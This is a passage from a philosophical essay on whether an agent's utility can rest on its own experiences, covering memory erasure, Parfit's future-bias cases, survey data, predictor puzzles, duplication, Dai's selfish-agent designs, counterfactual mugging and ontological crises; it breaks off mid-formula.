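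The 1997 paper required a "separate value judgement" that experienced utility is the right standard in a given case. Read suggests that it is only if the measure of utility captures everything the person felt and the episode leaves the rest of the person's life unaffected. He can't think of any real episode that meets the second condition. A perfectly erased pain might come closest, but erasing the patient's memories may not be enough. The patient might still tense up at the smell of an operating theatre without knowing why. The drug would have to undo such changes too for the extreme pain to count as a loss of exactly 10.

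### Bias towards the future

Parfit's thought experiment *My Past or Future Operations* introduces a different way to count experiences. You are in hospital for a safe but very painful operation. Surgeons perform it without anaesthetic, then give patients a drug to make them forget it. When you wake up, your nurse can't remember which of two patients you are. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or you will have a one-hour operation later today.

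Parfit says he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten hours. Lifetime-experience utility is higher with the single hour. Final-memory utility is the same either way, since he won't remember either operation. His relief makes sense only if he gives much more weight to future pain than to past pain.

He includes the drug to make the comparison fair. Without it, he might have painful memories of yesterday's operation, but he can't have memories of today's. With it, he has only a belief about each pain and the ability to imagine how bad it is. He thinks he would have the same preference without the drug. In a second version, he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the operation is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more hour to come. He would prefer to have suffered for five hours.

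Taken to its extreme, this bias leads to a utility function that counts only experiences after the present moment. That is also the most natural reading of the claim that an agent values only the experiences it anticipates, since nobody anticipates yesterday. In the erasure case, its verdict changes with time:

| What counts | Moderate pain | Extreme pain | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiences (L) | −5 | −10 | Moderate |
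| Final memory (F) | −1 | 0 | Extreme |
| Future experiences, judged before the procedure | −5 | −10 | Moderate |
| Future experiences, judged afterwards | −1 | 0 | Extreme |

A patient who counts only future experiences chooses the moderate pain and, once it is over, wishes that he had chosen the extreme one. He can foresee this wish, but it usually does no harm because he can't act on it. If his choices affect only the future and experiences simply add up, he will also make the same choices as a patient who uses L.

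Parfit asks whether it would be a mistake to lack the bias. He imagines a man called Timeless, who is just as gloomy after a ten-hour ordeal as he was before it. Timeless asks why it is better for the ordeal to be in the past, since it is as painful and as much a part of his life as ever. Most of us think he should be relieved, but we can't explain why just by repeating that the ordeal is over. One possible explanation is that time really passes, carrying the ordeal away from him. But in *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit leans towards thinking that time's passage is a myth, which he says supports caring equally about past and future experiences. He also thinks we would be happier without the bias, because as we approached death we could look back on our lives with as much pleasure as we once looked forward to them.

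Phillips argues in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* that, on plausible assumptions, future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational unless we find a new account of the bias.

### What people prefer in surveys

Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, gave 325 adults a case very close to the erasure case. They described a fictional brain disease with two forms, which require different but equally safe and effective treatments. One treatment causes an hour of intense pain that the patient will remember, and the other causes ten hours that the patient will permanently forget.

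Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it was over but they didn't yet know which one they had received. The researchers asked either what news they hoped to hear or which patient they would rather be. These percentages preferred the ten forgotten hours:

| | Hoping for news | Choosing which patient to be |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment still to come | 14% | 10% |
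| Treatment over | 41% | 27% |

An agent with final-memory utility would prefer the forgotten hours in all four cases. Few people preferred them when the pain was still to come, but more did once the treatment was over. We would expect that increase if some people count mainly future experiences. But Shardlow and his co-authors point out that people with the treatment ahead of them may have wanted to avoid the dread of ten hours of pain as well as the pain itself.

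In a second experiment, 89 people imagined that the treatment was over, and they were allowed to answer that they had no preference. Of these, 47% preferred the remembered hour, 33% preferred the ten forgotten hours, and 20% had no preference. The researchers then asked those who preferred the forgotten hours how long the forgotten pain would have to last before they changed their minds. About 60% of them said 25 hours or less. About a quarter would not change even at 100 hours, but they made up only about 8% of the whole sample. Parfit had thought that most people, like him, are completely indifferent to their past suffering unless the memories are painful. If so, far more people should have refused to switch.

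Of the 29 people who preferred the forgotten hours, ten said their main reason was that pain they can't remember didn't, in some sense, happen to them. They were answering a different question, about which experiences are their own. By contrast, about a quarter of those who preferred the remembered hour would still have preferred it if the remembered pain had also lasted ten hours. They seem to value remembering their lives, even the bad parts.

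Shardlow and colleagues also describe a 2022 study in which adults compared ten painful events in the past with one in the future. Most hoped to have had the ten past events if they would never remember them, but they had no clear preference if their memories were about to return. Some apparent concern about past pain may therefore be concern about remembering it.

### Killing for 100 dollars

A reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* proposed a test of whether people care about more than their perceptions. The reader asked whether you would kill someone for 100 dollars if the person making the offer could then drug or hypnotise you so that you would never remember it or find out. The reader thought you would probably say yes if your utility function depended only on your perceptions, and no otherwise.

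Another reader knew many people who might say yes for 100,000 dollars and a few who might for 1,000, but not very many who would for 100. Someone else would not have trusted the offer, because covering up a murder must cost at least a few thousand dollars. The original reader had meant to exclude such practical consequences.

The test of offering someone money to kill and then erasing his memory of the killing doesn't quite work, because amnesia removes only what he would feel later. With final-memory utility, he accepts if he expects to remember enjoying what he bought. With lifetime-experience utility, he refuses if his distress during the killing would outweigh the value to him of what the money can buy. With a perception-determined utility function, he can also refuse, because the function depends on every signal that reaches him, including the sight of the victim, and can give that sight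 any negative value.

We can improve the test by offering him a sedative that reduces d to zero. If he cares only about how his life feels, he should now accept. Someone who cares about the victim will still refuse, because the sedative doesn't help the victim.

Suppose he takes the money and wakes the next day with 100 dollars he can't account for. He may desperately hope that he didn't kill anyone, even if he is certain that nobody will ever find out. In a milder example from Parfit, someone may hope after a drunken evening that he did not disgrace himself, and hope this for its own sake, not for its effects on his future. Parfit thinks the bias towards the future doesn't apply to events that make us proud or ashamed.

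There is some evidence for this. *Future bias in action* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier study in which most people were biased towards the future about their own pleasures and pains, but not about events they didn't directly experience. So a man might not care at all about a forgotten pain but care very much about a killing he committed and forgot. If he does, he cares about what he did, not about any experience of his own, past or future.

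### A predictor who has already erased the torture

Suppose a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers you a large sum of money. It says that this morning it predicted your answer. If it predicted you would accept, it tortured you for what felt like a hundred years, then erased every memory and effect of the torture. If it predicted you would refuse, it did nothing. You feel well. Should you take the money?

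Someone who accepts may still care about pain she has forgotten, because this case combines a question about memory with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predictors. In the original puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box containing 1,000 dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because it favors the choice that would be the best news about how things stand. Causal decision theory recommends the choice with the best effects, which is to take both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in them.

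Suppose the money is worth 50 units, the torture is worth −1,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you count the torture and follow evidential decision theory, accepting is worth 50 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −940 and refusing is worth −0.01 × 1,000 = −10, so you refuse. If you count the torture but follow causal decision theory, you reason that the torture has either happened or not, and that accepting leaves you 50 units better off in both cases, so you accept. If you don't count the torture, you accept under either theory.

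| | Counts the forgotten torture | Doesn't count it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | Refuse | Accept |
| Causal decision theory | Accept | Accept |

Someone who refuses the predictor's offer therefore cares about the forgotten torture and treats her choice as evidence about the past. Someone who accepts may do so because of her view of memory, her view of predictors or both. We can test her view of memory alone by offering her the money today in return for a hundred years of torture starting tomorrow, followed by erasure of the memory. Under both decision theories, she should refuse this offer if she uses lifetime-experience utility and accept it if she uses final-memory utility. If she counts only future experiences, she refuses this offer but accepts the predictor's.

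We can also ask about past pain without erasing any memories. In *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, Tarsney (2017) describes an agent who must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future. Latham and his co-authors based a survey on this choice. In their story, aliens called the Predictors kidnap you and give you so many electric shocks that you lose count. Before releasing you, they offer you one last shock. They have already given you 10,000 shocks if they foresaw that you would accept, and 10,100 if they foresaw that you would refuse. Accepting therefore means 10,001 shocks in total, 99 fewer than refusing.

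In the story, one of the Predictors travels back in time to report your answer, so your choice affects how many shocks you have had. Causal and evidential decision theory then agree, and the only open question is whether past shocks matter to you. The researchers compared the answers of people given this choice with those of people who could only hope to be on one schedule of shocks or the other. In the 743 responses analysed, people were significantly less biased towards the future when they could affect the past, although a substantial bias remained. Part of our indifference to past pain may therefore come from believing that we can do nothing about it.

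Tarsney argues that cases like his undermine one defence of the bias, that it is a useful rule of thumb for creatures that can't affect the past. Such cases also show how the bias can make an agent incoherent over time. Suppose you count only future experiences and learn of the whole arrangement before the first shock. All the shocks are still ahead of you, so you want to accept the last one and suffer 10,001 instead of 10,100. But when the offer comes, accepting means one more shock and refusing means none, so you refuse. If you foresee this, you have a reason to bind yourself in advance, as Ulysses did. With lifetime-experience utility, you would accept at both times, but only because you would still give weight to thousands of shocks that were already over.

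## Which future experiences are the agent's own

The people in the Predictors' story assume that the next shock will hurt and that they are the ones it will hurt. Both assumptions can fail. Suppose a company offers to replace you overnight with a duplicate that has your memories and character and will receive every signal you would have received, except that its back won't ache. The company builds its duplicates from an unfamiliar material, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. Yours will wake up and say it is glad to be rid of the pain, whether or not it can feel.

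Let the rest of your life be worth 100 units with the backache and 110 without it, and let s be the probability that the duplicate is sentient. If you value percepts, you should accept, because a better set of signals will arrive whether or not anyone feels them. If you value experience, the duplicate's life is worth

110s,

because a life with no experiences in it is worth nothing to you. You should accept only if s is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

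Caring only about experience doesn't free an agent from facts it can't observe. An agent that values percepts avoids those facts, but it doesn't value experience, since it would accept the offer even if it were certain the duplicate would feel nothing. An agent that values experience needs a figure for s, which no percept can supply. The patient whose drug might paralyse him without stopping the pain had the same problem.

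You might refuse the offer because the duplicate wouldn't be you. Weber avoids this objection in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern* by imagining an injection that will destroy his capacity for experience tonight but leave the rest of his psychology unchanged. He says he would not fear this successor's torture or look forward to its ice cream. He might want it to finish his book or support his family, but then his concern would be for the book and the family. If a new backache drug had a probability of 1 − s of doing this to you, you would face the same calculation as before. Every patient who had taken the drug would report feeling fine, whether or not it had destroyed their capacity for experience.

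### Attempts to avoid the dilemma

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince and avoid the same injury again. If this is right, a duplicate whose inner states play the same roles as yours will feel what you would have felt.

Functionalism doesn't help an agent that values percepts, because the same percepts could arrive at a machine with different inner workings, such as one that looks up every response in an enormous table. It helps an agent that values experience, but only to the extent that the agent is confident in it. If the duplicate shares the agent's functional organisation, and would feel nothing if functionalism were false, then s is the probability that functionalism is true. An agent that is 90% confident in functionalism should turn the offer down, because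 declining has an expected value of 100 and accepting has an expected value of 99.

Trying the procedure wouldn't help either. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines offering to have half his brain and body replaced so that he can tell us whether he survived. But we know in advance what the resulting person will be inclined to believe, because he will be exactly like Parfit. The company's duplicate will likewise insist that it feels things, even if it feels nothing.

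A bolder response is to deny that there is a further fact to be uncertain about. Parfit describes a creature very unlike us, perhaps an insect or an extraterrestrial, that wriggles after an injury. We know everything about its behaviour and nervous system. A behaviourist might say that "it is in great pain" and "it is an unfeeling machine" are then two descriptions of the same state of affairs. Parfit finds this incredible. He doesn't argue the point, but his reaction carries some weight because he readily accepts that competing answers to other questions, including whether you will still exist tomorrow, can describe the same state of affairs.

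If the behaviourist is right, the agent no longer has to worry about s, but she also loses her reason for preferring experience to percepts. Like the occupant of the room, she would then have to decide which inner workings she cares about, and she may not be able to observe those of a successor.

She could also reply that the question rarely comes up. She knows that her brain feels things today, and it will be much the same tomorrow, so s is close to 1 for nearly everything she will ever choose. This is true, and it makes the dependence harmless most of the time. But the occupant of the room could say something similar, since most of her choices have nothing to do with devices behind wallpaper. Hidden facts matter less often to an agent who values only her own experiences, but they can still matter when an anaesthetic, an injury or a replacement part might affect whether she feels anything.

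### Whether it matters that the successor is you

Suppose the duplicate is certainly sentient. We can still ask whether its experiences are yours. Parfit's essay opens with a machine that destroys his body on Earth while recording the state of every cell. It sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and a replica takes over his life.

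Parfit argues that there is less to disagree about than there seems. He assumes that we have no souls or other indivisible selves, so a person's existence just consists in a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. He compares a person to a copse. If you already know about the trees on a hill, learning that they are a copse tells you something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the hill.

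Parfit's main evidence is a range of imagined operations that replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates. If none are replaced, the person who wakes up is Parfit, but if all of them are, we may think that person is only a replica. If there must always be a definite answer to whether the person is Parfit, then somewhere in between, replacing just a few more cells would mean that someone else wakes up instead. Parfit finds such a borderline hard to believe in, and nobody could ever discover where it was. He concludes that for some of these operations "Will it be me?" has no answer, and that we could know everything about what will happen without one.

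Parfit then argues that identity can't be what matters, because if it just consists in certain other facts, only those facts can be important in themselves. The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that those facts can get their importance from identity, so that facts about cells and memories matter because they add up to one's survival. He adds that if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, none of which matters in itself, so Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters at all. Parfit answers that he meant a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. He says that someone who knew all about a person's bodily and psychological continuity, and who understood the word "person", could work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out the facts about a person from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English.

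Parfit illustrates his view by imagining that he is partly paralysed and that his twin brother, whose body is not paralysed, is dying of a brain disease. An operation could graft Parfit's head onto his brother's body. Parfit would accept the operation without asking whether the resulting person would be him. If the person were not him, the only reason would be that his body below the neck had been replaced, and nobody would care much about that in itself.

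What does matter, for Parfit, is mostly psychological continuity and connectedness: the links of memory, intention and character that normally run through a life. Some of these come in degrees, so an agent who agreed with him could use a utility function such as

U = Σ c · v(e),

where the sum is over future experiences and c, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person who has each experience is connected to the agent now. A pain of 40 units in a half-connected successor would then count as 20. This agent doesn't need to know which experiences are strictly its own.

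One could also ask why anyone should care more about a pain because it will be hers. Parfit notes that it would be irrational to care more about a pain because it will come on a Tuesday. In *Self Matters*, Guillot and O'Brien (2023) defend the ordinary attitude of caring more about one's own pain with the example of a drug trial in which one of ten participants has taken something that will probably paralyse them. You feel sorry for that participant, but you feel something quite different when you learn that it is you.

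Kieran Setiya thinks that special concern for oneself has no first-personal justification. You know your own thoughts without having to infer them, but he thinks this doesn't justify caring so much about the person you know in that way. Guillot and O'Brien reply that you also act through yourself directly, and that an agent could hardly be indifferent to the condition of the thing her actions change. Setiya allows this, but says it makes you valuable to yourself only as a tool. They answer that you don't normally use yourself as a tool, since typing is different from lifting a paralysed hand with your good one and pressing its fingers onto the keys. If they are right, an agent must have some special concern for herself, but that is far from caring only about her own experiences.

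### Anticipating someone else's experiences

Weber argues that we can look forward to or dread experiences that are not our own, though it seems that we cannot. If so, the claim that an agent can value only the experiences it anticipates does not settle whose experiences count. In his example, a man who believes he is Joe Biden hears on the news that Biden will have a flu shot tomorrow. He imagines the needle going in and winces. If he heard instead that tormentors were coming for Biden, he would be terrified, and even if he were perfectly selfish, he would accept some pain now to prevent it.

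If this man's utility counts the experiences he anticipates, it depends on what happens to a stranger's arm. If it counts only experiences that will really be his, it depends on who he is, and he is wrong about that. Weber says the man's concern is reasonable given his beliefs, but that Biden doesn't objectively deserve it.

Anticipation also leaves out experiences that are clearly one's own. Someone blind from birth who will wake up able to see can't imagine what seeing will be like, so she can't anticipate it in Weber's sense. She still has reason to care how it goes. A defender of the anticipation view could say that she anticipates it under a description, as "whatever seeing is like". But if she can value something she can describe but not imagine, it becomes harder to explain why she couldn't value a working well in a village she will never visit.

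Weber's own account relies on what he calls phenomenal continuity. While you are awake, each moment of experience merges into the next. Sleep interrupts this stream, but yesterday's experiences still connect with today's because the same brain could have produced continuous experience in between. You anticipate an experience when you imagine it from the inside, place it in your future and assume that it is connected to your present experience in this way. He thinks this continuity is also what makes a future person someone you should care about as you care about yourself.

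| Successor | Keeps your psychology | Continues your stream | Deserves self-concern, for Weber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy on Mars, made while you stay on Earth | Yes | No | No |
| You after losing all capacity for experience | Yes | No | No |
| You after a brain zap that wipes every memory and trait while you stay conscious | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of two people you split into | Yes | Yes | Yes |

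Parfit disagreed about the brain zap, and thought he would have no reason for egoistic concern about a person who shared none of his psychology. Weber's main support is that most of us would dread that person's torture. That seems right, but an intuition about a brain zap is not very strong evidence. It is also slightly odd to let so much depend on what a sleeping brain could have done during the night.

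An agent that accepted Weber's account would have a second hidden fact to worry about, which is whether its stream of consciousness will continue. Suppose that going to Mars by ship would give you a future worth 80 units, and that the machine would give your successor a future worth 100. If k is the probability that the machine preserves your stream, you should use it only if 100k is more than 80. But everyone who steps out on Mars would remember stepping in whether or not their stream had continued, so their memories can't help you estimate k. An agent that followed Parfit could use the machine without knowing k.

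### Two successors at once

Splitting raises a problem even if both successors are sentient and fully continuous with the original. "My future experiences" then refers to two sets of experiences, and the agent needs a way to combine them.

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jacob Ross. A man whose life so far has been nothing but torture can remain one person and face ten more years of it, or split into two people, one facing ten more years and the other nine. Splitting is worse if he adds up his successors' suffering (19 years against 10) but better if he averages it (9.5 against 10). Averaging therefore gives him a reason to bring a second victim into existence, which almost nobody would accept.

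But averaging can seem natural to someone who wonders which of the two he will be. In another version, a coin toss decides which successor gets the shorter sentence, and Ross argues that a self-interested man must then expect 9.5 years. Noonan replies on behalf of David Lewis's theory that two people share the body from the beginning and separate at the operation. Before the operation, neither can single himself out in thought. Each knows that one will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither can ask "Which will I be?", so neither has an expectation of 9.5 years.

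How an agent combines its successors can also change which bets it takes. Armstrong (2011) finds that copies with the same information reach different decisions depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. A simple bet illustrates how the weighting matters. A fair coin is about to land, and if it comes up tails, a machine will copy you. Afterwards everyone can buy, for x units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if the coin came up tails. You must decide in advance whether all your successors will buy. Adding up their results, the policy of buying is worth

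½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so they should pay anything up to two-thirds of a unit. Averaging them, it is worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x,

and the limit is one-half. Nothing in the idea of valuing one's own experiences determines which is correct.

### Dai's copying case

Adding and averaging give the same answer in a case that Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory, raised in the discussion of his essay *Where do selfish values come from?* In this case, you are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

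If you value only your own future experiences, then before you are copied, you care about both copies' futures. You want the chooser to be generous, because generosity is worth 2 units in total and selfishness only 1. Once the copies exist, the chooser counts only its own future experiences. Generosity is now worth 0 to it and selfishness 1, so it takes the single unit.

| | Take 1 unit | Give the other copy 2 |
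|---|---|---|
| Before copying, added up | 1 | 2 |
| Before copying, averaged | 0.5 | 1 |
| After copying, to the copy that chooses | 1 | 0 |

You satisfy the axioms of expected utility before the copying, and the chooser satisfies them afterwards. But you can foresee a choice that you would like to overrule and, if you add up your successors' pleasure, would give up almost a whole unit to prevent. This is a failure of coherence over time. It differs from the case of the holidaymaker who cancels her trip once the anticipation is over, because here all the pleasures at stake are still in the future for both you and the copy.

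The trouble comes from the word "own". You and the chooser both follow the rule of maximising one's own future experiences, but the rule covers two streams of experience when you apply it and one when the chooser does. Weber needs this result. He notes that continuity must run forwards in time, since otherwise each half of a split person would owe the other the concern it owes itself. Noonan similarly thinks that self-interested reasons can appear only after a split, when each person can think of himself as "I". On his view the chooser makes no mistake, but you still have a reason to restrict its choice.

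A world-based agent that gives equal weight to pleasure in either copy would want the 2 units at both times. World-based values can still lead to conflict between copies. Someone who wants above all that *she* should write a great novel could quarrel with her copy over which of them writes it. But she could change her goal to "that one of us writes it" and still have a world-based utility function. An agent that values only its own experiences could not make a similar change and remain that kind of agent, because it is defined by valuing only the experiences that are its own.

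### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's essay asks how one could build a selfish agent at all, and distinguishes three designs:

- The agent scores its own percepts, as AIXI does.
- The agent has a fixed world-based utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
- The agent has a world-based utility function that changes. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

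With the changing function, you care about both copies until they wake up. Then one sees a red room and the other a blue one, and each stops caring about the other. With the fixed function, the two copies still share a single goal after waking, so they can't disagree about what the chooser should do. If the description fits both copies equally, the chooser gives away the 2 units.

Dai thinks that humans can't have started with the fixed design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. That leaves a design based on percepts or one with a changing function, and he says an agent of either kind would want to rewrite itself. He supports this with a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*.

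Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You knew nothing about this until now, and you will never meet Omega again. Do you pay?

Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

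0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars,

while the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged from where you stand, paying just loses 100 dollars. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory tell you to refuse. Updateless decision theory, which Dai devised, tells you to pay. An agent that follows it chooses a whole policy using its prior and keeps to that policy whatever it later observes.

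After seeing tails, an agent that scores its percepts and updates in the usual way gives the heads world a probability of 0, so it keeps its money. An agent with the changing function also keeps its money, but because it has stopped caring about the self who would have seen heads. Before the toss, both would have wanted to become agents that pay.

The mugging is weaker evidence against selfishness than Dai's copying case, which causes trouble for the selfish agent in particular. The mugging causes trouble for any agent that updates on the coin in the usual way, whatever it values. If the woman who pays for wells planned to spend all the money on repairs, and she updated this way, she would refuse Omega too, since paying would mean 100 dollars less for wells and no benefit to anyone in the world she is in.

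### Replies to Dai

A reader of Dai's essay thought that selfishness doesn't require a detailed self-description, because an agent can point to itself. A computer's memory might hold a number that means "the data starting at this position on the disk". The number still refers to the same data if you move the whole computer, but it refers to something else if you copy it to another machine. In the same way, a person's goals could refer to whoever's head they are in.

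This is a plausible account of how people can be selfish, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because copying a person copies the pointer, and each copy's pointer refers to that copy. An agent could avoid the conflict by fixing the reference before the copying, for instance to "everyone who continues from the person now sitting in this chair". It would then have a fixed function that covers both copies, and whichever copy was choosing would no longer favour itself.

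Other readers doubted that the mugging tests anything. One invented No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to people who would refuse Omega and nothing to people who would pay. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, then paying Omega is the better policy only if

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

which means that p is below about 0.33. So whether it is good to be a person who pays depends on whom you expect to meet. Nesov's defenders answer that the puzzle specifies Omega, and that you need only commit to paying in exactly the situation he describes. That seems fair as a reading of the puzzle, but it makes the puzzle a poor guide to which agents do well in general.

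Another reader offered a more ordinary version. Two tickets remain in a draw for 10,000 dollars, and while you are out, your neighbour Bob spends 100 dollars of his own to buy one for you. It loses. Some readers thought you would clearly owe him the money. But this case differs from Omega's because you will see Bob again, as one of them pointed out, and you may want him to do you such favours in future.

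Another of Dai's readers asked whether the mugging was the only objection to scoring percepts, since the mugging doesn't seem to have a right answer. Dai replied with the copying case, which involves no predictor or coin. No-mega is irrelevant to that case, and it doesn't require deciding whether to care about a world that never happened.

The agent could accept the conflict and bind itself in advance. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent loses 1,000 dollars if it refuses to pay Omega. In the copying case, the agent could have the machine deliver the 2 units without asking. This works when the agent has warning and a way to enforce the commitment, but an agent that needs to bind itself is still incoherent over time, as Ulysses was.

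A more thorough agent could rewrite its values permanently. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time, and sketch positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory. So a forward-looking agent might be content to leave some designs unchanged. But a selfish agent would still have difficulty deciding which values to put into such a design.

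Dai describes two options. You could freeze your values as they are now, and so always favour the person you are today and her successors. Or you could decide that letting your values change with each observation was a mistake, and rewind them. If human selfishness does work through values that change in this way, rewinding to before your first observation would leave you caring about everyone equally. A machine would freeze its values, since that best serves the values it has now, but a person might wonder whether those values deserve to be kept. Dai also considers leaving the inconsistency in place, because we might value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien. He doesn't choose among the three. An agent that wants only its own experiences would presumably freeze its values, and it would then have to specify exactly whose experiences it will go on caring about.

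### Forgetting which one you are

Before they open their eyes, the two copies have the same information, and neither knows which copy it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless attitude as "You're all your copies at once." Until you learn which copy you are, you can act as if there were no fact about it.

If learning something separates you from your copies, forgetting it may reunite you with them. Suppose two worlds differ by one particle of light, which hits your eye in only one of them and makes you see a faint red flash. On this proposal, you existed in both worlds until the flash, because your experiences in them were the same. The flash splits you in two. If you then forget it so completely that it never affects anything else you do or notice, the two of you merge, and you exist in both worlds again. It would follow that people can exist in more worlds by giving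 themselves amnesia.

With this power, an agent that values only its own experiences could apparently improve its prospects by forgetting bad news. The obvious objection comes from a case with a hundred copies of one person, each in a separate prison cell. The guards pick one copy at random to shoot in the morning, and they warn her. She has a ray that erases memories, and she reasons that if she erases the warning, she could be any of the hundred, with a 99% chance of living. She uses the ray, but the guards have already chosen her and still shoot her in the morning.

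The proposer accepts that the ray doesn't save the condemned prisoner, and argues that the proposal never implied it would. If you are all hundred prisoners at once, the shooting destroys a hundredth of you whether or not anyone forgets the warning. If each prisoner is a separate person, the condemned one will be shot even if she forgets the warning.

This answer works, but it removes most of the proposal's practical interest. Forgetting may change how many worlds contain someone who counts as you, but it doesn't change what happens in any of them, apart from the forgetting and its effects. The prisoner is like JGWeissman's agent, which arranges to believe in a good result. If her survival is worth 100 units, she will think her prospects are worth 99 after she uses the ray, but by her present estimate they are worth 0 whether she uses it or not. Her one good reason to use it is that it will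 spare her a night of dread.

The same goes for the patient in the erasure case. Suppose a hospital operated on two exact copies of him, anaesthetised only one, and then erased both copies' memories of the operation. There might be a sense in which each copy was both of them, but the copy without anaesthetic would still have felt pain.

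## Valuing things that may not exist

The copy who had no anaesthetic was in pain whether or not anyone remembers it, and the device behind the wallpaper may be in pain too. In both cases, we assumed there is a fact the agent can be right or wrong about. But an agent can also value something that doesn't exist, or that has no clear place in a true description of the world.

Suppose a widow leaves out a meal every Sunday for her husband's ghost. She wants the ghost to be content, and just believing that it is content would not be enough for her. If there are no ghosts, has she got what she wanted? Anyone with a world-based utility function may face a question like this. Someone who values only her own experiences seems to avoid it, since nobody doubts that she has experiences. (Almost nobody, as it turns out.)

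### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, thinks this difficulty goes far beyond ghosts. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility and whose picture of the world consists mostly of latent variables, which are things the agent infers but doesn't observe. We infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches our eyes. We could never confirm some of what we infer. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

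Most of what people value depends on the true values of latent variables, not on anyone's estimates of them. Wentworth imagines a machine that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank them. If he ranks worlds low when he sees a news photograph of a mass grave, but doesn't notice the killings in other worlds, the machine may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

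This raises a puzzle about what the inputs to Wentworth's values are. People cared about each other's happiness before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs can't be complete physical descriptions of the world. But they wanted other people to be happy, not just to seem happy, so the inputs can't be their own estimates either. The pointers problem is to say which features of the real world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model. Wentworth thinks that until we can do this, talking about whether his values are satisfied is a "type error", like asking whether the number seven is north of Paris.

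Ghosts are actually one of the easier cases. Say the widow values a contented ghost at 5, a miserable one at −5 and no ghost at 0. A meal costs her 1 unit and would make a miserable ghost content. If g is the probability that there is a ghost and that it is miserable without the meal, leaving the meal out is better than not doing so by

10g − 1,

so she should do it if g is above 0.1. If she becomes certain that there are no ghosts, she will stop, and her values won't have changed at all. She only needs to have given some utility to a world without ghosts.

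In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) makes a similar point about losing faith in God, which others had offered as an example of people surviving a drastic change in their picture of the world. Dai doubts that the change is very drastic, because a world without gods is just a special case of a world with gods, in which the number of gods is zero.

Losing faith could still upset a believer's choices. One of Dai's readers imagined someone for whom the slightest difference in God's displeasure outweighs everything else. This ranking breaks the continuity axiom. Nearly every act has some small chance of pleasing or displeasing God, so her other preferences almost never affect what she chooses. If she loses her faith, she has to rely entirely on those preferences, though she may have given them very little thought.

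### People the agent will never think of

The woman who pays for wells might value the happiness of everyone alive, including billions of people she will never hear of. Wentworth argues that an agent never needs to work out its total utility, only how its acts would change that total, so she would not have to consider all those people before choosing.

Let her utility be the sum of everyone's happiness, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, and suppose a well affects only the 300 people in one village. Ignoring what the well costs her,

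EU(pay) − EU(don't pay) = Σ (E[uᵢ | pay] − E[uᵢ | don't pay]),

where the sum covers only those 300 people, because everyone else's happiness is the same either way and cancels. Her model of the world can work like a computer program that has a rule for producing any part of a very long list, and produces only the parts it needs. If she hears tomorrow about a village she had never thought of, the rule that everyone's happiness counts already covers it.

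This shortcut works only if the terms are separate. Suppose she instead cares about average happiness, and can help bring into existence one more person, whose happiness would be 5. Doing so raises the average only if the average would otherwise be below 5, so her choice depends on billions of lives that she can't affect and knows almost nothing about.

The same cancelling explains why nobody could work out all of her values from her behaviour. Let k be the weight she gives to the happiness of people in some distant country, and suppose that nothing she does ever affects them. Their happiness contributes the same amount to her utility whatever she chooses, so she would make the same choices if k were 1, 0 or even −1. She could still tell us what she would do if she could help them, and she might be right, since people have many dispositions they never get a chance to act on.

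### Replacing the agent's model

An agent that keeps learning may eventually replace its whole model of the world, and its utility function may then have nothing to apply to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is an agent's account of what kinds of things exist and how they behave. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined.

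An agent that values percepts can avoid the crisis, because the set of signals it could receive stays the same whatever it believes about their source. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change things in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. Let U(t) be the utility of state t in the old model, and φ(t | s) the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to t. The new utility function is

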